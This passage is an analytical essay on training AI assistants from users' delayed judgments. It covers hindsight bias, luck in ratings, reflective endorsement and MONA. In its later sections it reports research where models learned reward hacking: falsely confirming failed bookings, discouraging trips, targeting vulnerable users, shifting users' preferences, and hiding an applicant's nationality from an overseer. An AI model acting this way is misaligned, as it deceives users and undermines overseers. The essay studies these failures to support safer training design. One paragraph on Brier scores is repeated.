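Learning a result also makes it seem more predictable than it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible results. Some students did not learn how the event ended. Four other groups each read that a different one of the results had happened, which was false for three of the groups.

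Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Reading that an outcome had happened raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The supposed outcome also changed which facts they considered important. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they overestimated what they would have known.

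The evidence for hindsight bias in this design is less consistent than the size of the original effect suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online record of replication attempts, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

If the bias affects users, it would lead them to penalize honest uncertainty. Suppose an assistant says that a plan will probably work but could fail, and it fails. The user may then feel that the failure was obvious and the assistant should have seen it coming. A developer could ask users to judge the advice only by what anyone knew at the time, but the students in both experiments could not reliably do that.

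### Advice that works 70% of the time

Suppose a user asks which of two training courses will help them find a job. Among people like them, 70% find work after course A and 40% after course B. Course A is the right advice, but 30% of the people who follow it will not find a job and may well say they regret it. A developer who sees one of their ratings can't tell whether the advice was bad or the user was unlucky.

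Comparing two users does not solve this. If one follows advice A and the other follows advice B, there is a 42% chance that only A works, a 12% chance that only B works and a 46% chance that both users get the same result. If raters choose at random when the results are the same, they prefer B, the worse advice, 35% of the time.

Averaging over many users reduces the effect of luck. Using the usual thresholds for a reliable comparison, a developer needs about 40 answers per course to detect the difference between success rates of 70% and 40%. If B worked 65% of the time, the developer would need about 1,370 answers per course, which would take about 27,000 invitations per course at a 5% response rate.

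Averaging also requires the developer to decide which cases are alike. Course A's 70% could be 80% for three-quarters of users and 40% for the quarter who have no savings to live on while they study. If course B works for 50% of that quarter, an assistant trained on the overall average would still recommend A to them. Dividing users into smaller groups fixes this, but each group then needs its own 40 or 1,370 answers.

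The developer must also average how much each outcome is worth to the user. Suppose course A leads to a job 70% of the time, and that a job is worth 10 points to the user, failing is worth −5, and staying put is worth 0. Course A is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 points on average. But if everyone who fails regrets taking the course and nobody regrets staying put, the regret rate is 30% for course A and 0% for staying put. Training on regret alone would therefore make the assistant too cautious.

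People's ratings can have the same bias. In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if it would have won. So a rating can depend on luck with the rejected option as well as the chosen one. Showing evaluators everything, as oracle hindsight does, helps when the missing information is a fixed fact such as a television's resolution, but it adds more luck to the rating when the missing information is how a gamble would have turned out.

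Simulation makes it easy to reduce the effect of luck, provided that the world model's probabilities are right. A real user lives through only one outcome, but a developer can have the model generate 20 outcomes for the same advice and show the evaluator all of them.

### Judging what was knowable

Baron and Hershey accept outcomes as fair evidence in two situations. One is a series of similar decisions, where each result helps people estimate the odds for the next. The other is when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, since a bad result may then indicate that the decision-maker ignored something. The simulated shop fits the second situation. The chatbot had product data that the customer lacked, and luck played almost no part in the result, so a television without 8K resolution was good evidence that the chatbot had misled the customer.

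For decisions that depend more on luck, they suggest reanalyzing the decision from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. Conversations with an assistant suit this method because the transcript records the user's question and the assistant's answer. A reviewer could rate the advice using the transcript and the information available that day, without learning what happened next.

This takes more time than a survey and often requires expertise. It also gives up the main benefit of waiting, which is knowing the result. A reviewer without that knowledge may share the assistant's mistake, just as a simulator can.

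A compromise is to divide the work between two reviewers. The first sees the result and lists facts that turned out to matter and that someone could have checked at the time. In the earlier example of the participant who repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, the list would include the policy's earlier repeal. The second reviewer rates the advice using the list and the transcript, without seeing the result. Some hindsight bias will remain, because knowing the result affects which facts the first reviewer considers important.

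If the assistant gives a probability, the developer can score that instead of the decision. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. An assistant that honestly says 70% for course A averages

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

Suppose an assistant forecasts whether users will get a job, and each has a 70% chance. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If the assistant says 70%, its average score is 0.21. If it says 95% to please the user, its average is about 0.27. The exaggerated forecast scores better each time a user gets the job, but the honest one scores better over many users. This method only works for questions with a clear result, so it can't score advice about whether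 the job was worth wanting.

### Do people know why they chose?

A follow-up survey might also ask users to explain their ratings, which would help with credit assignment, but the explanations may be less reliable than the ratings. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to compare pairs of situations and choose the one in which they would rather have an AI draft the reply. The situations varied in the urgency of the email, the effort needed to reply, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine.

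Effort was the best predictor of people's choices, with a correlation of about 0.6, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. But urgency was the most common theme in people's explanations of their choices, appearing in 20.3% of the reasons they gave immediately after each choice and 66% of the reflections they wrote in a final survey.

Most of that increase comes from the format, so it isn't good evidence that the later accounts are much worse than the immediate ones. The reflections mentioned 2.8 themes on average, compared with 1.03 for the immediate reasons. As a share of all the themes people mentioned, urgency rose only from about 20% to about 24%. People also completed the survey right after the task, so the study can't show how explanations change over several weeks.

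The study does show that people were wrong about their own reasons at both times. Lai and colleagues built a rule that weighted the four factors by how important people said they were, and it predicted 57.7% of choices. Equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights based on the factors' actual influence predicted 61.3%, although the researchers calculated that last set from the same participants' choices. Users' answers to a follow-up survey are therefore more reliable about what they did and whether they would do it again than about which part of the advice misled them.

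### When the person who judges has changed

Even a perfectly informed later judgment could come from someone with different values. The philosopher L. A. Paul explores this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as having a child, can both teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't simply compare how satisfying each life would be, because they don't know what parenthood will be like for them and may later judge it by values they don't yet have. Paul suggests that the choice depends partly on whether the person wants to discover who they would become.

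Suppose a woman who loves city life asks an assistant whether to take over her parents' farm. If she does, she may come to care about the land and be glad five years later that she took it over. If she stays in the city, she may be just as glad that she stayed. In that case she would later approve of either answer, so a developer could not use her approval to tell which advice was better.

People may often come to approve of a choice because they made it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected option less. The effect was strongest when their original preferences were weak or uncertain, as they often are for people who ask what to do. A developer could check for this effect by comparing people who received different advice about the same kind of decision. If 80% of both groups are glad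 afterwards, their approval is weak evidence that either group got better advice.

One solution is to give every version of the person a veto. Kanwal and Tran describe a rule, considered earlier by Carroll and colleagues, that lets an assistant act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by all the preferences the person might have. The woman's present self would probably veto the farm. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, so an assistant that followed it would often do nothing.

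Kanwal and Tran give the decision to the later self, within limits. Their reflective-endorsement constraint is

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

Here τ is the trajectory, the whole course of events, including changes in the person's beliefs and preferences. θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time T, and D measures how dissatisfied the person is with the trajectory, judged by those preferences. D is high if they think some readily available change would have made things better. The tolerance ε is the most dissatisfaction the developer will accept. The assistant aims for the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, rather than the smallest possible D. The constraint rules out ways of pursuing well-being that the person would later reject.

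The result can depend on the choice of T. If the woman hates her first winter on the farm but loves the life by the fifth year, the advice fails the test at six months and passes at five years. Kanwal and Tran mention alternatives, such as requiring endorsement throughout a period, but with any of them someone still has to choose the period. They also leave open how to measure D and which parts of the trajectory count as changeable. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch, and they report no experiments.

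Kanwal and Tran add other constraints, because the later self may be mistaken or may have changed for bad reasons. One forbids the assistant to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Another limits how far and how fast the assistant can shift those preferences compared with a baseline, which matters if it has learned to change them. But someone has to choose the baseline, and they note that comparing with no intervention works poorly when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence. They conclude that the problem has no definite answer until someone decides which changes in values count as improvements.

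### Living with a choice or thinking it through

Reflective endorsement can also mean approval after informed, unhurried thought, whether or not the person has lived with the result. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave, treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can just supply it. The situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills.

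| | Endorsement after living with the result | Endorsement on informed reflection |
|---|---|---|
| When the person can give it | After months or years | At any time, even before acting |
| What they know | What the chosen option was like | The relevant facts, but not how the choice will feel |
| Effect of luck | Large in any single case | None, if they don't know the result |
| Whose values count | Those they have after the change | Those they have when asked |

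The constitution's test is hypothetical, so Claude has to predict what the person would endorse. That prediction can be wrong in the same ways as a user's forecast of how advice will turn out. A developer can check some of these predictions by giving users any facts they lacked and then asking them the reflective-endorsement question from the follow-up survey.

Neither standard is enough by itself for the farm decision. The woman can study the accounts and talk to other farmers, but she cannot learn by reflection whether she would come to love the work. If she moves and loves it, that doesn't show that her earlier reasons for staying in the city were mistaken. For most requests, such as choosing a course or fixing a program, the user's values will barely change, so the two standards should usually agree once luck is averaged out. Where they disagree, it is better for the developer to record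 both than to train on the later one by default.

### The charge of paternalism

An assistant trained on later judgments will sometimes resist what a user wants now because of what the user is expected to want later. Critics can fairly ask who gave the developer the authority to do this. Anderson and colleagues take the objection seriously because any measure of well-being includes contested values, and pushback can become coercive. Pushback may also fail to achieve its aim, since people can react against heavy-handed guidance and stop listening.

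Anderson and colleagues reply that users choose the well-being mode and can overrule the assistant or leave. They don't claim this removes all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design still influence what people choose. They want developers to audit these as well, and to disclose what each mode optimizes for.

Consent answers much of the objection for ordinary advice, because a user who asks for a coach has agreed to hear criticism and can ignore it. Consent is a weaker answer when the advice could change the user's values, because the user can't know in advance who they would be agreeing to become. Another problem is that follow-up answers are rare, so a model trained on them mostly learns what other people came to endorse. If 70% of people who left secure jobs were glad a year later, the model may nudge everyone toward leaving, including a user who cares about security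 more than most of them did.

The assistant could instead tell the user about the 70% and let them weigh it, but the wording would still matter. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Saying "70% were glad" rather than "30% regretted it" could have a similar effect, so the assistant should give both figures.

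## Can a model learn to win later judgments without helping?

When a user rates advice a month later, the rating depends on what they have found out, what they expected and what they now care about. An assistant that keeps talking to them during that month can influence all three. Training on later ratings can therefore reward this influence, whether or not the advice was good. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it.

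### Ways to earn an undeserved rating

The simplest way is to keep the user from finding out that the advice was bad, as with the shopper who never learned about the cheaper dishwasher. Outside a simulation, people often find out by talking to a friend, and flattery may make that conversation less likely. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then asked about the person they would normally consult. Compared with the neutral group, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through, by 0.26 standard deviations, and expected to need more effort to feel understood by that person, by 0.18 standard deviations. These are feelings and expectations, so they don't show that fewer participants went on to ask for a second opinion.

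Even a modest drop in the share of users who find out that the advice was bad can matter. In the earlier calculation, flattery lost its 0.46-point lead if half of users found out and a third of those blamed the assistant. If flattery cuts the share who find out to a quarter, it keeps a lead of 0.21 points.

An assistant can also win a later judgment by lowering the user's expectations. Someone told that a training course leads to a job for only 40% of people will be delighted to get one, even if the true figure is 70%. Scoring the forecast itself would catch this, because a forecast of 40% has an average Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 for an accurate forecast of 70%.

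A third way is to steer users toward choices that rarely get bad ratings, such as never starting the business.

The assistant can also give users an excuse for failure in advance. If it says that a plan will work "as long as you stay confident," a user whose plan fails may blame their own nerves. Developers can't simply forbid such conditions, because good advice often includes them. A savings plan, for example, depends on the saver keeping up the payments. The evidence that users would excuse the assistant in this way is indirect. Some of the Claude users who regretted sending messages it had drafted blamed themselves for ignoring their intuition. Kanwal and Tran also cite research showing that people are more likely to persist with a failing course of action if they have already invested in it. A user who has put money into a bad plan may still be defending it when the survey arrives.

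Finally, the assistant can change what the user cares about, and the user may then sincerely approve of advice they would once have rejected.

### When the assistant shapes the judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyze when training rewards an assistant for changing people's preferences. Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores everything the assistant does. Carroll and colleagues instead give the person a different reward function, R_θ, for each "cognitive state" θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the assistant takes action a in situation s, the transition function

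T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of each possible next situation s′ and next cognitive state θ′. The assistant's action can therefore change both the world and the person who will judge it.

A developer then has to choose whose scores to add up. If the person judges everything at the end, after H steps, the total is

U = R_θH(step 1) + R_θH(step 2) + … + R_θH(step H)

where θH is the person's cognitive state at the end. That state determines the score of every step, including those taken before the person's mind changed.

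In the paper's main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone for one step turns him back. In each state, Bob scores the assistant's actions as follows.

| | Shows conspiracy theories | Leaves Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at first | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

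Suppose the assistant takes three actions. The table shows what it earns in total from two policies, depending on when Bob judges it.

| Who judges each action | Always shows them | Always leaves Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at that moment | 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

An assistant trained on Bob's final judgment learns to show him conspiracy theories every time. It does so even if it can take only one action, because the converted Bob gives that action 100 and the unconverted Bob gives the alternative only 10. If Bob instead judges each action as it happens, the first conspiracy theory scores −100. Over H steps, the assistant then earns 100H − 200 by converting him and 10H by leaving him alone, so converting him scores higher only if there are at least three steps. Judging only at the end removes this deterrent,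 because the unconverted Bob's objection doesn't count. Carroll and colleagues describe training on the final judgment as "carte blanche" for influence.

The case for delayed judgments rests on the idea that people's judgments generally improve with time. That idea is sound when time gives the user more information, as when a television arrives and turns out to lack 8K resolution, but it fails when the assistant has also been changing how the user judges.

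Trusting Bob's original self would not always work. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI personal trainer urges her to exercise. She objects, but after exercising she wants the trainer to urge her in future. Her scores and the effects of the assistant's actions are the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the trainer. No formula that uses only the scores can therefore reject the conspiracy theories and accept the exercise. A developer would need other information, such as whether the assistant's statements were true.

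Waiting longer before judging has mixed effects. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait pleases a reader at once but leaves them disillusioned, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it and one that looks further ahead avoids it. But a longer horizon also gives the system more time to benefit from changing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two cognitive states and a change that can't be reversed. If the person gives higher scores on average after the change than the best they would have given without it, then over a long enough period the system scores higher by causing the change, however much this lowers its scores at first. This result applies when the person judges each action as it happens.

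These examples are deliberately simple. The researchers chose the scores and assumed that a single action reliably changes someone's mind. The analysis therefore shows that the incentive exists, but not how far a real assistant could change its users' values.

### What models learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of influence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, collected new ratings of the updated model, and repeated the process several times.

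In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. They then made a choice, and the result could affect their ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues had the users enjoy the harmful choice, and the model learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic. Still, users gave these ratings after they had acted, and the ratings rewarded the wrong advice because the pleasure came before the harm. A survey sent a week after someone's first cigarette would have the same problem.

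In another setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the tool failed, but the user could not see the error. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it admitted the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, carry on as if it had not tried, or talk the user out of the trip, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped falsely confirming bookings but learned to discourage users from booking instead. The researchers point out that users would probably have discovered the false confirmations eventually. A delayed rating would therefore catch them, but it would probably miss the discouragement. Someone who stays home because the assistant warned about the weather never learns that the booking failed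 and may even be grateful.

Williams and colleagues also simulated people who wanted support for problems such as drug use or violence. Only some of these users rewarded the assistant for encouraging them. Even when such users made up just 2%, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On existing tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than the original model.

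A survey of all users would have trouble detecting this too. If the targeted 2% later realize what happened and lower their ratings by three points on a seven-point scale, the average falls by only 0.06 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting that drop takes about 9,800 answers per group, or 196,000 invitations at a 5% response rate. Surveying vulnerable groups separately would work better, if the developer can identify them.

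Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the conversations about drugs and violence, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer.

All the users in the study were simulated, and the researchers prompted some of them to reward bad advice. Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. But most of the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, it was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. The study therefore shows what a model learns from exploitable ratings, but it provides little evidence about plans that unfold over weeks.

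The GPT-4o update and the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues showed that exploitable ratings also exist outside simulations. But many users noticed GPT-4o's flattery, so it was easier to detect than behavior aimed at a small minority would be. We can't tell from either case whether a commercial assistant has learned to single out the users who give exploitable ratings.

### Return visits can reward dependence

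Developers can already use return visits as a delayed signal, since users who come back after a week or a month have had time to act on the advice. But a high return rate would look like success whether people came back because the advice worked, because it didn't and they still have the problem, or because they have come to depend on the assistant.

The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests how flattery could raise return rates without improving people's lives. At the end, people who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by an average of 0.56 points. Among people who used the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. The sycophantic chatbot did not significantly increase how well people felt understood by others, or their intellectual humility. The researchers scheduled the conversations, so the experiment did not measure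 whether people would have returned on their own.

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update brought test users back more often. A few months later, the company still cited return visits as evidence of usefulness. It looks at monthly as well as daily returns. The monthly figure arrives later, but an assistant can raise both by becoming a habit.

Return rates can shape an assistant even if they are never used in its training. If a company repeatedly releases whichever version brings more people back, it selects for whatever makes them return. This selection is much weaker than direct training because the company compares only a few versions at a time.

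The pressure is stronger when a company trains a model to predict return visits and uses the predictions to choose what each user sees. Carroll and colleagues analyze this process for recommendation systems:

1. A model predicts how each possible recommendation will affect a long-term measure, such as whether the user stays with the service.
2. The system shows the user the item with the highest prediction.
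3. Engineers record what users do and retrain the model on the new data.
4. The system uses the updated predictions, and the cycle repeats.

The system never plans more than one recommendation ahead, but each cycle improves its choices as measured by the long-term outcome. If the predictions are accurate enough, it eventually behaves like a system that planned for that outcome from the start, including by influencing users when that improves the outcome. Carroll and colleagues caution that real predictions are imperfect, users and content keep changing, and companies often filter the results.

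A chatbot developer would create a similar cycle by regularly retraining its reward model on ratings that users give a month after a conversation. Each new version of the chatbot would learn from the ratings of the previous version's users, including any whose standards that version had lowered.

### Approving each step before seeing its results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes keeping outcomes out of the training signal altogether. It mainly addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one to earn an undeserved reward. Training on a distant outcome rewards the whole sequence. As AI systems become more capable, their overseers may not understand such a plan well enough to object.

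Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) replaces those later rewards with a forecast:

reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with what comes next. The overseer can spend as long as necessary on it, and even commission research, but must not base it on what happened after the action. The assistant can still learn to do things that help only much later, if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

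Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for each valid, correct test, whether or not the tests covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. It then earned high rewards for code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards but wrote better code. Both methods gave the same rewards for each step, but MONA did not use the reward for the code to train the model's test writing.

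In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only that summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant earning $61,468 and spending $61,113, the summary was favorable, but for an otherwise identical English applicant, it described her "extremely low disposable income" as a concern. With MONA, changing the nationality had no such effect.

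The researchers once accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information, so the penalty probably did not teach the model to hide it. The comparison between the two training methods does not depend on whether the penalty caused the hiding.

Another version of the loan experiment is directly relevant to simulated hindsight. The researchers gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the loan decision, and used the result as approval in place of an overseer's forecast. The first model again learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary, and the copy acted on it. This happened because the measure of success wrongly rewarded decisions based on nationality, though Farquhar and colleagues present it as a failure of hindsight feedback in general. In the simulated shop, a television either had 8K resolution or didn't,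 so the outcome was a good measure. The objection is strongest when the later judgment is flawed or open to influence, as Bob's was.

MONA has drawbacks too. An overseer's forecast can't reward a good idea whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts thought was a blunder until it helped win the game. MONA also doesn't stop single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. An assistant can still make the overseer too optimistic about a reply. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix sycophancy in a single answer, and they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

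### A bakery lease under both designs

Suppose a user wants to open a bakery that will support their family. In one conversation, the assistant helps them write down what would count as success. In the next, it recommends a shop to lease. Six months later, the user rates the help.

The assistant could go wrong in either conversation. It could endorse a pretty shop on a quiet street because the user already loves it. Or it could write an easy definition of success, such as paying the rent and having some regular customers, so that almost any shop will seem to have been a good choice. The second error resembles the easy programming tests.

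| | Hindsight feedback | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| What the training trusts | The user's judgment after the result, real or simulated | The overseer's forecast when the assistant replies |
| Endorsing the quiet street | Penalized once the user sees how few customers come | Approved if the overseer also likes the shop |
| Writing an easy definition of success | Rewarded if training credits both conversations with the later rating | Approved only if the overseer thinks the definition is good in itself |
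| Giving odd advice that works for reasons nobody foresaw | Rewarded | Not rewarded |

Farquhar and colleagues recommend using forecasts and finding other ways to prevent single-step errors, which they expect to be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities. They also rank ways of producing approval by safety. They consider the overseer's own predictions safest, followed by simulated outcomes and then real outcomes, which make MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. Showing the overseer a simulation of the bakery's first six months would therefore help catch the mistake about the street, but it would give up some of the protection against the easy definition. The ranking is based on the researchers' informed judgment, and they have not tested it systematically.

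A more promising combination would use outcomes to inform the overseer but not to score the advice. The overseer could learn from the accounts of several hundred earlier bakeries how often shops on quiet streets survive, then judge the new recommendation before anyone knows how it turns out. The assistant couldn't improve its score by influencing this user's later rating.

The protection would weaken if the overseer learned to predict users' ratings instead of the bakeries' results. Easy definitions of success raise ratings, so the overseer would learn to approve them, and regular retraining would recreate the cycle that Carroll and colleagues describe. Farquhar and colleagues raise a similar concern about asking a prediction market for approval. In the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer that the model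 had cheated. The overseer should therefore learn from records that the assistant can't easily influence, such as revenue and closures, and should have to explain each approval.

A developer could also choose the method by type of task. When someone asks a single question about a television, the assistant has only one step to mislead them, so MONA offers no protection and judging the answer in hindsight can help. An assistant that remembers a user for months and helps them set their goals has many chances to shape the eventual rating, so the overseer should decide whether to approve each step without seeing that rating.
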